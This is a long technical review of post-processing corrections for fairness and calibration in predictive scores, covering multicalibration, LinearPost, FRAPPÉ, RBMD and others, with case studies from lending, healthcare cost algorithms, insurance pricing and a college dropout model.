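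The Hébert-Johnson algorithm rounds scores into bins at every step, so the effects of a poorly chosen bin width can compound. With augmented features, the corrector rounds only once, at the end, and users can try different widths without repeating the boosting. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that this final rounding is necessary in general, because without it tiny differences between scores can produce a very large calibration error. Their guarantee covers the worst test in the collection, whereas earlier theory for MCGrad covered the average test. The method does not necessarily need less data than the older algorithms, since richer trees take more cases to fit.

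### Language models' confidence and personalized medicine

A language model's confidence in an answer can also be treated as a score, with the answer's correctness as the outcome and kinds of question as the groups. A model might be calibrated overall but overconfident about medicine and underconfident about geography. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied the correction to such scores to improve them in general, rather than to ensure equal treatment of groups of people. According to Hansen and colleagues, Detommaso's team found that the standard algorithm overfits easily, and addressed this by stopping early and adapting the bins to the data.

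A Princeton senior thesis, *The Effects of Multicalibration on Fairness Violations in Personalized Prediction Models* (2026), examined whether multicalibration can keep personalized models from making patients worse off. These models use a patient's group, such as sex or age band, to improve predictions, but some groups may get worse predictions than a generic model would give them, or may get better predictions by misreporting their group. The experiments covered three clinical datasets, three kinds of model and four ways of preparing the training data.

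Multicalibration helped in only one of the four data setups, in which the training data was balanced so that each group had the same mix of outcomes, while the correction data kept its natural base rates. With this setup, no group in a mortality dataset was worse off than under the generic model in calibration or error rate, and patients in a sleep apnea dataset had much less to gain from misreporting their group.

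This success may have come mostly from correcting an error that balancing the training data introduced. Suppose the true base rates are 5% in one group and 20% in another, and balancing raises both to 50%. A patient with an average risk for their group then scores about 0.5, which is far too high in both groups, but by different amounts. Shifting each group's logits by a constant might have corrected most of this error without multicalibration. The multicalibration correction also changed the order of patients within groups, so some groups were ranked less accurately than under the generic model. Random forests showed no improvement on the mortality data because deaths were too rare.

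### When the correction is worth applying

Correction helps most when scores were developed elsewhere, are used on a large and varied population, and are too high for some groups and too low for others. It usually helps a well-trained in-house model much less. Before correcting anything, an institution can check whether its scores need it by comparing average scores with outcomes in each group. If the gaps are no larger than chance would produce, the scores don't need correcting.

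If the calibration gaps are real, Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression or another ordinary calibration map first, since it takes little time and may bring the worst group within an acceptable limit. Multicalibration makes sense for the gaps that remain, provided the groups are large enough. At a true rate of 20%, distinguishing a gap of 0.05 from chance (two standard errors) takes about 256 people. With ten score bins, a group needs about 2,560 people if its scores are evenly spread. Every subgroup in the Clalit study was larger than that, but Hansen and colleagues allowed groups as small as 0.5% of a dataset, or about 50 people in MEPS. For groups of that size, an institution can correct the group's average but not each score level.

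The institution also needs to know why a group's scores are wrong. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticizes researchers who adjust a model without asking why it was wrong. Its examples include the Framingham heart disease model, which overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the model's average risk factors and incidence with local ones but did not discuss why it had failed for those groups. The cause can determine whether a correction helps. If 10% of a group develop a disease but doctors diagnose only six in ten of them, a correct score of 10% looks too high. Multicalibration would lower it to 6%, and the group could lose access to care it needs.

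A correction may change few decisions or none. An institution should therefore test the corrected scores on recent cases it did not use for fitting, count how many decisions change in each group, and keep the old scores if the new ones are no better.

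## Correcting scores without knowing a person's group, 2024 to 2026

A bank may know the race or sex of the past borrowers it uses to fit a correction, but not of new applicants. Applicants may refuse to state their group, and US credit and employment law limits its use. Group thresholds and optimal transport both need the applicant's group to produce a new score or decision. When the group is unknown or can't be used, a correction can use group labels only during fitting, and must adjust new predictions using the applicant's score and other features.

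### What the missing label costs

Suppose the lender in the two-group example wants demographic parity but sees only scores. It can approve high scorers with probability $a$ and low scorers with probability $b$. The approval rate is then $0.5a+0.5b$ in A and $0.3a+0.7b$ in B. These rates are equal only if $a=b$, so the lender would have to ignore the score. Its most accurate option would then be to refuse everyone, which is right 56% of the time. If it knew each applicant's group, it could reach parity with 74% accuracy.

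Other features can partly replace the group label. Suppose each applicant's neighborhood helps predict their group but adds no information about whether they will repay. This table shows the most accurate rule with exact parity, depending on how well neighborhood predicts group.

| Share of people whose hint is right | Decisions changed (of 200) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 74% |
| 90% | 23 | 73.1% |
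| 70% | 34 | 69.8% |
| 50% (no information) | 80 | 56% |

A weak hint also harms people the correction is meant to help. When the hint is right 70% of the time, the best rule rejects 34 high scorers whose neighborhood suggests they belong to A, but seven of them belong to B. The approval rate falls from 30% to 23% for B and from 50% to 23% for A.

### A linear rule with a group predictor

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, worked out the best rule for this situation. Their method, LinearPost, needs two predictors, one for the outcome and one for the group. For a yes-or-no outcome under demographic parity, it approves a person with features $x$ if

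$$S(x)\ge\sum_g P(G=g\mid X=x)\,t_g,$$

where $t_g$ is the threshold for group $g$. Each applicant therefore faces a mixture of the group thresholds, weighted by how likely they are to belong to each group. If the group is known, one weight is 1 and the rule reduces to ordinary group thresholds.

With the 90% hint, the thresholds are 0.843 for A and 0.157 for B. A high scorer whose neighborhood points to A has a 94% chance of belonging to A, so their threshold is 0.80, which equals their score. LinearPost adds a tiny random number to break such ties, and about half of these applicants lose their loans. A high scorer whose neighborhood points to B has a threshold of only 0.26.

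A linear program finds the thresholds. It needs features from a sample of people but no further outcomes or group labels, because the two predictors stand in for both. The general version also handles several outcomes and overlapping groups. For each possible decision $y$, it adds a charge to the expected loss $r(x,y)$ and picks the decision with the lowest total:

$$r(x,y)+\sum_k P(\text{group }k\mid X=x)\,w(y,k).$$

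The weights $w$ lower the penalty for decisions that a group receives too rarely. Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare people with the same outcome, but the lender doesn't know the outcome when it decides. The second predictor must therefore estimate group and outcome together, for example the chance that an applicant is in B and will repay.

The lender cannot later move the cutoff to approve more people without upsetting parity. It would have to solve the program again.

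### How errors in the two predictors matter

Errors in the outcome score reduce accuracy but not fairness. Xian and Zhao prove that, if the group predictor is exact, the error rate exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most twice the average distance between the score and the true probability. The same limit holds for the transport method with known groups.

Errors in the group predictor can affect both. If $\alpha$ is the gap that the corrector allows, the actual gap is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$, where

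$$\varepsilon\le\max_k\frac{2}{P(\text{group }k)}\sum_{\text{cells}}\big|E[(\hat g_k(X)-g_k(X))\,\mathbf 1\{X\in\text{cell}\}]\big|.$$

Here $\hat g_k$ is the predicted probability of belonging to group $k$, $g_k$ is the true probability, and a cell contains everyone with the same outcome score and the same predicted group probabilities. The group predictions only need to be right on average in every cell, which is a form of multicalibration, so they can be very uncertain for individuals.

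Calibrating the group predictor over the whole population is not enough. In the lending example, half of all applicants are in A, so a predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance of being in A is calibrated overall. But it makes every decision rule look fair, because it counts half of any set of approved people as members of A. The linear program would find no gap to correct, and the real gap of 20 points would remain. The true shares in A are 62.5% of high scorers and 42% of low scorers. A predictor that gave those probabilities would reveal the gap, but a rule based only on the score could still close it only by approving high and low scorers at the same rate.

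Calibration also does not limit the loss of accuracy. The proven limit depends on a stricter error, $\varepsilon'$, which measures how far the predictor is from the truth for individuals. When each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, the limit is $2\varepsilon'/(\alpha+\varepsilon')$, where $\alpha$ is the gap the corrector allows. With $\varepsilon'=0.02$, the limit is 18 percentage points if the allowed gap is 20 points, and 57 if it is 5. Real losses may be much smaller, but Xian and Zhao constructed a case that matches the limit up to a constant factor.

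Errors in the group predictor affect small groups most, because the formula for $\varepsilon$ divides by the group's share of the population. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 applicants get loans, and group C has 200 members, of whom 60 (30%) get one. If the predictor overstates the chance of belonging to C by an average of just 0.01 among approved people, it counts 40 members too many. C then appears to have 100 approvals among 240 people, or 42%, which hides the ten-point gap between its true rate and the overall rate of 40%. In a group of 5,000 with 1,500 approvals, the same error would move the estimated rate only from 30% to 30.6%. The problem is worse for equalized odds, which splits each group by outcome. If a tenth of the population belongs to a group with a base rate of 20%, only 2% of the population are in that group and have the outcome.

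Xian and Zhao tested LinearPost without group labels on four datasets, including 1.66 million census records and 393,423 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. In most cases, it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the other post-processing methods. Methods that retrain under a fairness constraint could be more accurate, but they mostly failed to make the gap between groups as small. Recalibrating the predictors often improved fairness or accuracy, though not consistently. Models that received the group label were generally more accurate, and in most cases LinearPost could shrink their gaps further.

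### An additive correction

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, avoid a separate group predictor. Their method keeps the original model and learns a function $T(x)$ of all the features, which it adds to the logit:

$$\ln\frac{S'}{1-S'}=\ln\frac{S}{1-S}+T(x).$$

Like the "fairness adjuster" of Eberhard and colleagues, it minimizes the size of the change plus $\lambda U(S')$, where $U$ is any measurable penalty for unfairness. The method uses group labels only to compute this penalty during fitting. The group can also be a continuous quantity, such as age, which earlier post-processing methods could not handle.

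Eberhard and colleagues proved that such a correction matches constrained training in linear regression. FRAPPÉ's proof also covers logistic regression. If $z$ is the new logit, log loss is

$$E[\ln(1+e^z)-Yz].$$

When an ordinary logistic regression minimizes this loss, its errors $Y-S$ are uncorrelated with every feature. If $z$ is a linear function of the same features, then $E[Yz]=E[Sz]$, so replacing the outcomes with the old scores does not change the loss. Correcting the model while staying close to the old scores therefore gives the same model as retraining on the outcomes with the same penalty.

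The proof does not cover neural networks, but Ţifrea and colleagues found similar trade-offs for them, even when a linear $T$ corrected a three-layer network. With two different penalties, computing a full range of trade-offs on the Adult census data took 11.7 and 14.8 minutes, compared with 85.4 and 113.4 minutes for retraining. On random forests, the method cut the equalized-odds gap by 32% to 53% on four datasets compared with the projection method of Alghamdi and colleagues, and raised prediction error by at most 2%.

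FRAPPÉ's advantage over retraining was greatest when few people in the data had group labels. With so few labels, the retrained model overfitted the fairness penalty, and stopping its training early to prevent this made its predictions worse. The retrained model barely beat a crude rule that gives a random share of people the favorable decision. FRAPPÉ reached similarly small gaps between groups with much better predictions, because the original model had already learned from all the outcomes.

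### Counting changed decisions

FRAPPÉ penalizes changes to scores, but an institution may care more about how many decisions change. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, designed a method called RBMD (Ratio-Based Model Debiasing) for this purpose. Like the decision-tree wrapper of Soen and colleagues, it multiplies the logit by a factor that depends on the person's features:

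$$\ln\frac{S'}{1-S'}=r(x)\,\ln\frac{S}{1-S}.$$

Here a small neural network computes $r$. As in adversarial debiasing, a second network, the adversary, tries to guess the person's group from the new score. Training minimizes

$$\text{log loss}-\lambda_{1}\,(\text{adversary's loss})+\lambda_{2}\,E\big(r(X)-1\big)^2,$$

so it rewards accurate scores that leave the adversary guessing, and keeps $r$ near 1, where scores do not change.

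At a cutoff of 0.5, a decision flips only if $r$ is negative, so the penalty in the last term is greater than 1 for every flip, however confident the old score was. With $r=-0.1$, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.49 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.45, and the penalty is 1.21 for both. The penalty therefore works roughly like a count of changed decisions. Only the log loss penalizes a reversal more when the old score was confident and right.

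The researchers tested RBMD on COMPAS and on Law School, a dataset of US law students, with race as the group and logistic regression as the original model. They compared it with adversarial debiasing, LinearPost with and without group labels, and the reject-option rule, which reverses uncertain decisions. RBMD gave better trade-offs than LinearPost without labels on Law School and similar ones on COMPAS, and it nearly matched adversarial debiasing on both. LinearPost with group labels did better than RBMD on both datasets, and the reject-option rule did better on COMPAS.

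The researchers sorted all the corrected models into a grid by accuracy and fairness, then compared the number of changed decisions only among models in the same cell. RBMD changed the fewest decisions in nearly every cell. The exception was on COMPAS, where LinearPost with labels changed slightly fewer, but the difference was within the noise. The comparison left out cells with fewer than two RBMD models, so it does not cover levels of fairness and accuracy that RBMD rarely reached. On Law School, most of the changes in a typical corrected model turned unfavorable decisions into favorable ones, so the correction was mainly levelling up.

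Di Gennaro and colleagues followed this in 2025 with COMMOD, which computes $r$ from a few weighted sums of features so that experts can see what drives the changes. At similar accuracy and fairness, it changed fewer decisions than FRAPPÉ or LinearPost without labels, except among the least fair models, where all the methods stayed close to the original. In one COMPAS example, it changed 8% of decisions and raised the ratio of the two groups' favorable rates from 0.60 to 0.78, while accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. Those figures imply that about three quarters of the changes made a correct decision wrong.

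The 2025 paper also proves which changes raise that ratio fastest when the corrector knows everyone's group. In the lending example, B's approval rate is 0.6 times A's. Ten more approvals in B raise the ratio to 0.8, while ten fewer in A raise it only to 0.75. Adding approvals in B raises the ratio more than removing them in A for any number of changes below 20, the difference between the groups' approval counts. This calculation ignores accuracy, which adding approvals in B may reduce more than removing them in A.

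### Why an insurer wants few changes

Several employees of the insurer AXA co-wrote the RBMD paper, whose main example is pricing for non-life insurance, such as car or home policies. Pricing experts commonly build models from simple curves, one for each feature, so that they can justify every price. They also check that prices fit the company's business goals and customers' expectations, since an unexplained increase can drive customers away and damage the brand. A correction that changes many prices undoes some of this work, even if the new prices are just as accurate on average.

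The experiments do not test this case directly, because they count reversed yes-or-no decisions, and a premium can rise by 20% without any score crossing 0.5. An insurer should also measure the average change in price and the largest increases. RBMD's penalty on $r$ helps here, as most of its scores on Law School stayed close to their old values, whereas adversarial debiasing scattered the scores.

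### Averaging over both labels

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a much simpler correction for models that take the group label as an input. The corrector runs the model twice for each person, once with each label, and averages the results:

$$S'(x)=\tfrac12\big(f(x,0)+f(x,1)\big).$$

The method runs the model on each person twice, once with each group label, and moves the score by half the difference between the two outputs. It needs no training and no knowledge of the person's real group, but whoever applies it must be able to query the model with a label of their choice. An institution that receives only finished scores can't use it. The method also has nothing to correct if the model never takes the label as input.

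The average removes the group label's direct effect but not the effect of features that differ between groups. It guarantees parity only if the other features are independent of the group, which they rarely are. Arévalo and Oliva also state that the remaining equalized-odds gap is at most half the average difference between a person's two outputs. This can't be true in general, because a model that ignores the group label gives each person two identical outputs. The bound would then require a gap of zero, but income or education can still produce a gap.

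The table shows the gap in favorable decisions between two groups, in percentage points, before and after averaging.

| Dataset (groups) | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 18.7, 11.6 | 19.3, 18.4 | 18.5, 16.5 |
| COMPAS (race) | 23.6, 16.3 | 18.3, 13.4 | 18.2, 14.1 |
| German Credit (age) | 10.7, 5.1 | 6.0, 4.3 | 7.0, 4.1 |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.7 percentage points in every case, but most of the gap usually remained. On Adult, the random forest's gap barely changed, probably because features such as marital status already contained most of the information the model could get from sex. The reject-option rule, which uses the real label, cut the gaps on Adult to about 5 points but reduced accuracy by more than 6 points.

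The largest improvement on Adult is also doubtful. In a separate check on the logistic regression, the gap was 18.7 points with the true labels, 17.8 with every label flipped and 11.6 with the average. For an ordinary logistic regression with a cutoff of 0.5, the gap after averaging must lie between the other two, so these three figures can't all come from the same model and cutoff.

### Mixing in a simpler model

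Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, mix the original score with that of a very simple model:

$$S'=\alpha S+(1-\alpha)S_{\text{simple}}.$$

The simple model uses only one or two features, chosen so that its gap is small. It uses years of education for Adult and the severity of the charge for COMPAS. The weight $\alpha$ can be the same for everyone or depend on a person's features, and is chosen using FRAPPÉ's objective. The new score always lies between the two models' scores. The method also works for survival curves, which give the chance that a patient is still alive at each later date. A mixture of two survival curves is still a valid survival curve, while an additive correction could make the chance of survival rise over time.

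With a constant weight, the gap between the groups' average scores is $\alpha$ times the original gap plus $1-\alpha$ times the simple model's gap. Suppose the lender's simple model gives everyone the overall base rate, 0.44, so its gap is zero. Halving the original gap then requires $\alpha=0.5$ and adds 0.0216 to the mean squared error, almost five times the 0.0045 that partial transport adds with group labels. In this example, no correction that uses only the score can halve the gap with less added error.

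In tests on six datasets, neither this method nor FRAPPÉ was consistently better. On law students' grades, several versions of the mixture cut the disparity measure from about 0.027 to 0.01 with a modest rise in error. On insurance charges, FRAPPÉ changed the disparity very little, and the mixture reduced it clearly only when the weight varied between people and the original model was a neural network. Zhao and Ng also report that the mixture beat several older methods on accuracy and two fairness measures at once. But the comparison favors the mixture, because they counted a win if any of its many settings did better on all three measures on the test data, while most of the older methods had only one setting.

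### Whether the group has really gone

The main objection to these methods is that they reintroduce group membership through other features. Two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because one has features more typical of group A. LinearPost does this explicitly. Ţifrea and colleagues object to inferring people's groups when the model is used, citing ethical concerns and the harm that biased data can do. Yet their own correction was correlated with gender on the Adult data, and among people of the same gender it still varied with marital status and family relationship. Zhao and Ng likewise warn that the features in their simple model may act as proxies for gender or race.

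Xian and Zhao's theorem suggests this is hard to avoid. The most accurate fair rule that doesn't use group labels depends on each person's probability of belonging to each group, so a method that comes close to it must use much of the same information, even if it never computes that probability. Leaving out the label therefore does not satisfy someone who objects to any difference in treatment based on group. It also gives people a new reason to object, because a member of B who resembles people in A now faces A's stricter threshold.

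One practical advantage of an explicit group predictor is that the corrector can test it on people whose group is known, including small groups, and recalibrate it where it is wrong. With FRAPPÉ or RBMD, the corrector can only measure the gaps that remain after the correction, and measuring them also requires labelled people from every group. But an explicit predictor produces a guess about every applicant's race or sex, so the institution has to decide who may see those guesses and whether to keep them.

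## Corrections on models that an institution cannot open, 2019 to 2026

A correction fitted from outside the model moves scores towards the outcome the institution has recorded. If that outcome is a poor measure of what the institution cares about, even a well-fitted correction won't fix the mismatch. A well-documented example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

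### A score that was right about costs

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
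| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated within groups as a forecast of costs. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to the barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, and to discrimination and mistrust.

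Calibrating the score to cost within each group would replace it with the group's average cost at that score. Black patients' predictions would rise by about 3% at the median and 4% at the top relative to white patients', which would leave most of the gap in illness. A more accurate cost model would not help either. Suppose each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a patient's annual cost, and Black patients cost $1,801 less than equally ill white patients. A perfect forecast of average cost would then give a Black patient the same score as a white patient with 0.6 fewer conditions. Multicalibration for cost would only bring scores closer to that forecast.

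Changing which outcome the model predicted made a large difference. The researchers trained three new models on the same features, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
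| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on 3.7 million patients. It and the researchers then tried predicting an index of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84%.

Obermeyer and colleagues also estimated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. It did not add any white patients from below the cutoff, though some of them must also have been very ill, so the 26.7% in the table is probably a better guide to the effect of retraining the model.

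A hospital could achieve much of this improvement without the manufacturer's help. In another simulation, the researchers enrolled the same number of patients at each level of the original score, but chose those with the most predicted chronic conditions. Black patients would have made up 26.9% of the program instead of 19.2%, and the program would have reached 6.4% of all active chronic conditions instead of 3.3%. The hospital would need to fit a second model to its own records, but it would not need access to the first.

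### One threshold method in eight evaluations

A correction can also fail when the recorded outcome is sound. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested ThresholdOptimizer, the group-threshold method in the Fairlearn toolkit, in eight evaluations. Two of these used the same law school data. Each evaluation included two or three ordinary models, giving 21 combinations of model and evaluation. The study measured the largest demographic-parity gap between any two groups.

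| Gap before correction | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.069 to 0.092 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The study sensibly recommends checking the starting gap before applying a correction, but the last row is weak evidence that correcting a nearly fair model backfires. It covers only two loan datasets, and one of the three gaps widened from 0.018 to 0.019.

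Four of the five failures in the first row came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A single person's positive rate is either 0% or 100%, so one defendant could determine the largest gap. In a group of seven with a true rate of 50%, the measured rate is off by 16 percentage points on average.

When the study left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set, the correction narrowed the gap for all three COMPAS models and all three models of census income data. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the correction had widened the gap from 0.545 to 0.714 with all groups included, but it narrowed the gap from 0.385 to 0.187 without the small groups. Overall, the gap narrowed in 13 of 14 cases, up from 9. A minimum of 30 is still low, since a rate measured on 30 people has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. Leaving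 a group out of the measurement also doesn't improve the predictions for its members.

The fifth failure came from fitting thresholds on the model's training data, as Fairlearn's documented examples do. A random forest nearly memorizes its training records, so its scores separate the two outcomes far better for those records than for new people. Thresholds fitted to the training scores therefore don't suit new people's scores. On data about 395 mathematics students, the correction widened the random forest's gap between the sexes from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds fitted on held-out data, the gap shrank to 0.007.

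The student figures are noisy. If the test set contained a fifth of the students, matching the share used for the COMPAS and census data, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.11, so the 0.007 is partly luck. A medical spending survey of 15,830 people gives firmer evidence. There the random forest's gap rose from 0.089 to 0.253 when the thresholds came from the training data, but fell from 0.086 to 0.037 when they came from held-out data. For the other two kinds of model, held-out thresholds brought smaller improvements than training-data thresholds, perhaps because holding out data left fewer records for training.

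An institution that buys a finished model usually avoids fitting a correction on the same data used to train the model. But some vendors sell platforms that build a model from the customer's own past data, and those customers should fit any correction on later cases.

### Parity by predicting more defaults for everyone

On consumer loans, boosted trees predicted default 2.8 times as often for the quarter of borrowers with the lowest incomes as for the quarter with the highest, although actual defaults were only 1.44 times as common. The correction lowered the ratio of predicted defaults to 0.97. It also raised the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted, so at least half of the people flagged would have repaid. A lender that refused everyone flagged would refuse the income groups at similar rates, but would give low-income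 borrowers far fewer loans than before the correction.

Much of this rise probably came from a change that had nothing to do with fairness. The uncorrected models used a cutoff of 0.5. For the corrected ones, the study chose thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of people without the outcome who get a negative decision. With base rate $\mu$, flagging someone with probability $p$ raises the first rate in proportion to $p/\mu$ and lowers the second in proportion to $(1-p)/(1-\mu)$. Flagging therefore helps if

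$$\frac{p}{\mu}>\frac{1-p}{1-\mu},\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p>\mu.$$

The best cutoff is the base rate, about 0.2 for these loans, even with no fairness constraint. Ordinary accuracy falls because the lender now flags people with a 30% risk of default, most of whom would repay.

The same change may explain why the correction seemed to harm a nearly fair model of farm loans. The actual default rate was 5%, but boosted trees flagged about 2% of businesses before the correction and 16% to 19% after it. The largest gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but a 3-point gap is relatively small at these higher rates. The ratio between partnerships and corporations moved from 0.65 to 1.04, close to parity.

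The study's accuracy losses, which reach 15.9 percentage points on the law school data, therefore come from both the parity requirement and a different cutoff. Separating the two effects would take a third set of decisions that maximizes balanced accuracy without requiring parity, and the study did not test one.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues could not run corrections on the vendor's dropout model itself, so they built a replica with boosted trees, the kind of model the college's platform had selected, and treated it as closed. They trained the replica on half of the 168,550 student records, used a quarter to calibrate it and fit six corrections, and tested the results on the remaining 42,138.

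A positive prediction here means that a student will finish, which keeps the student off the advisors' lists. A false positive is therefore a student who does not finish and whom no advisor contacts. The table shows the results of trying to equalize predictions for domestic and international students.

| Correction | Predictions changed | Predicted to finish, domestic / international | False positive rate, domestic / international |
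|---|---|---|---|
| None (calibrated model) | | 75.6% / 91.6% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| One tuned threshold for everyone | 942 | 79.4% / 91.6% | 49.9% / 56.4% |
| A separate map for each group | 0 | 75.6% / 91.6% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| Reject option | 1,141 | 71.3% / 92.1% | 38.4% / 58.2% |
| Flipping predictions with high bias scores | 76 | 75.6% / 91.2% | 43.8% / 55.1% |
| Replacing predictions with a second model's | 706 | 75.6% / 95.6% | 43.8% / 77.3% |
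| Group thresholds for a 50% positive rate | 15,485 | 47.0% / 43.6% | 16.4% / 8.7% |

Two corrections widened the gap they were meant to close. The reject option gives the favorable decision to uncertain cases in the disadvantaged group, and the researchers' implementation treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group but already had the higher positive rate. The method that uses a second model also treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. It estimates how each student's prediction would change with a different group label, then replaces some predictions in the smallest group. All 706 changes went to international students, in every one of 20 runs with different random seeds.

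Those changes raised the false positive rate for international students from 56.3% to 77.3%. The published rates imply that about 84% of international students finished, compared with 66% of domestic students, so roughly 2,760 international students in the test set did not finish. The increase took about 580 of them off the advisors' lists, so about four in five of the changed predictions were wrong. McConvey and colleagues call international students the advantaged group because the model more often predicted success for them, but a struggling student who is predicted to succeed is less likely to get help.

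The researchers ran both methods again, this time treating the group with the lowest positive rate as disadvantaged. The reject option now narrowed the gap from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points but raised the false positive rate for domestic students from 43.8% to 49.9%. The other method changed no predictions. McConvey and colleagues warn that a low positive rate is also only a proxy, since it does not show why groups differ or what help students need.

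The last correction in the table came close to parity by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. The researchers chose the 50% target, and parity did not require it. About 82% of students had a positive prediction before the correction. Setting every group's rate to 82% would have kept the total caseload the same and changed about 3,300 predictions instead of 15,485. The study's results therefore reflect the badly chosen target more than the effect of requiring parity.

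### Fairness theatre

For gender, the researchers tried to equalize true positive rates. The method that flips predictions with high bias scores reduced the gap between women and men from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, but only by predicting success for almost everyone. The false positive rate rose from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men. Based on the published rates, about 3,400 of the 4,842 changed predictions removed a student from the advisors' lists who would not finish.

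McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the measures on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students and advisors stay the same or get worse. They blame contracts that let a college adjust only the outputs, so its staff work on the measures they can change. They do not use the term to imply deliberate deception. They also do not apply it to corrections that change almost nothing, since these leave the dashboard as it was.

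No correction clearly helped the smallest gender group, which combined students with non-binary identities, students who declined to answer and students with missing data. It had 154 members in the whole dataset and 42 in the test set. The published rates imply that 18 of those 42 finished, and the calibrated model correctly predicted success for 12 of them. The group's true positive rate was therefore 67%, with a confidence interval from 43% to 88%, compared with 97% for women and 93% for men. Three corrections each raised it to 72% by correctly classifying one more student. Flipping predictions raised it to 100%, but also increased the number of students wrongly predicted to succeed from 7 to 16 of the 24 who did not finish.

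Some of these failures result from how the methods were adapted. The method of separate maps normally trains a full model for each group, and the method behind the 50% target was designed to make predictions equally reliable across groups, not to produce parity. The researchers also could not check how closely their replica's predictions matched the vendor model's.

The recorded outcome is also a problem here, because the college counts everyone who leaves a program as unsuccessful, including students who transfer elsewhere. The researchers also lacked records of which students had received help. If help led some of them to finish, the data make similar students look less in need of it.

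### How gaps change after a correction

An institution may correct its model successfully and find that the gap returns. In Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, the theory covers one cause, a change in base rates. It assumes that within each group, people with the outcome keep the same mix of features over time, as do people without it. True and false positive rates then stay the same, so equalized odds survives. But a group's rate of positive decisions is

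$$r=\mu\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\mu)\,\mathrm{FPR},$$

which changes with the base rate $\mu$.

Suppose the lender in the two-group example approves 30% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. In A, it approves 48% of repayers and 12% of defaulters. If A's base rate falls from 50% to 40% and B's stays the same, A's approval rate falls by $0.36\times10=3.6$ percentage points, to 26.4%. Parity then fails, although the lender has changed nothing. It would hold only if the two groups' base rates happened to change in ways that kept their approval rates equal.

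The lender can detect this before any new loans fall due. Solving the formula for the base rate gives

$$\mu=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}},$$

which is $(26.4-12)/36=40\%$ in the example. It can then multiply the odds of everyone in A by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, which lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.73, and choose new thresholds.

Asiaee and Aryan tested this approach on simulated shifts. On synthetic data, it reduced the demographic-parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020. Resetting the thresholds to equalize approval rates among recent people, without adjusting scores, reduced it to 0.023. An institution that only wants parity can therefore use this simpler method, which does not depend on the assumption about features. Equalized odds still held in the tests, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers built the shifts so that only base rates changed.

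Real patient records, however, show that hospitals can't count on equalized odds lasting. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 cases from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. They then evaluated the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, with 1,739,666 cases in all. The share of patients without the outcome whom the models correctly classified changed over time for both sexes and all three outcomes, and the gap between women and men widened. Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, that share should have stayed constant in each group at a fixed cutoff.

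Recalibrating on the whole population returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to nearly its original size for readmission, limited its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia. In the pneumonia model, it improved men's calibration more than women's, so the calibration gap in later years was larger than it would have been without recalibration. Men made up 91% of cases, so they largely determined how recalibration changed the model. These models had no fairness correction, so the study shows that gaps drift in practice but not how quickly a correction stops working.

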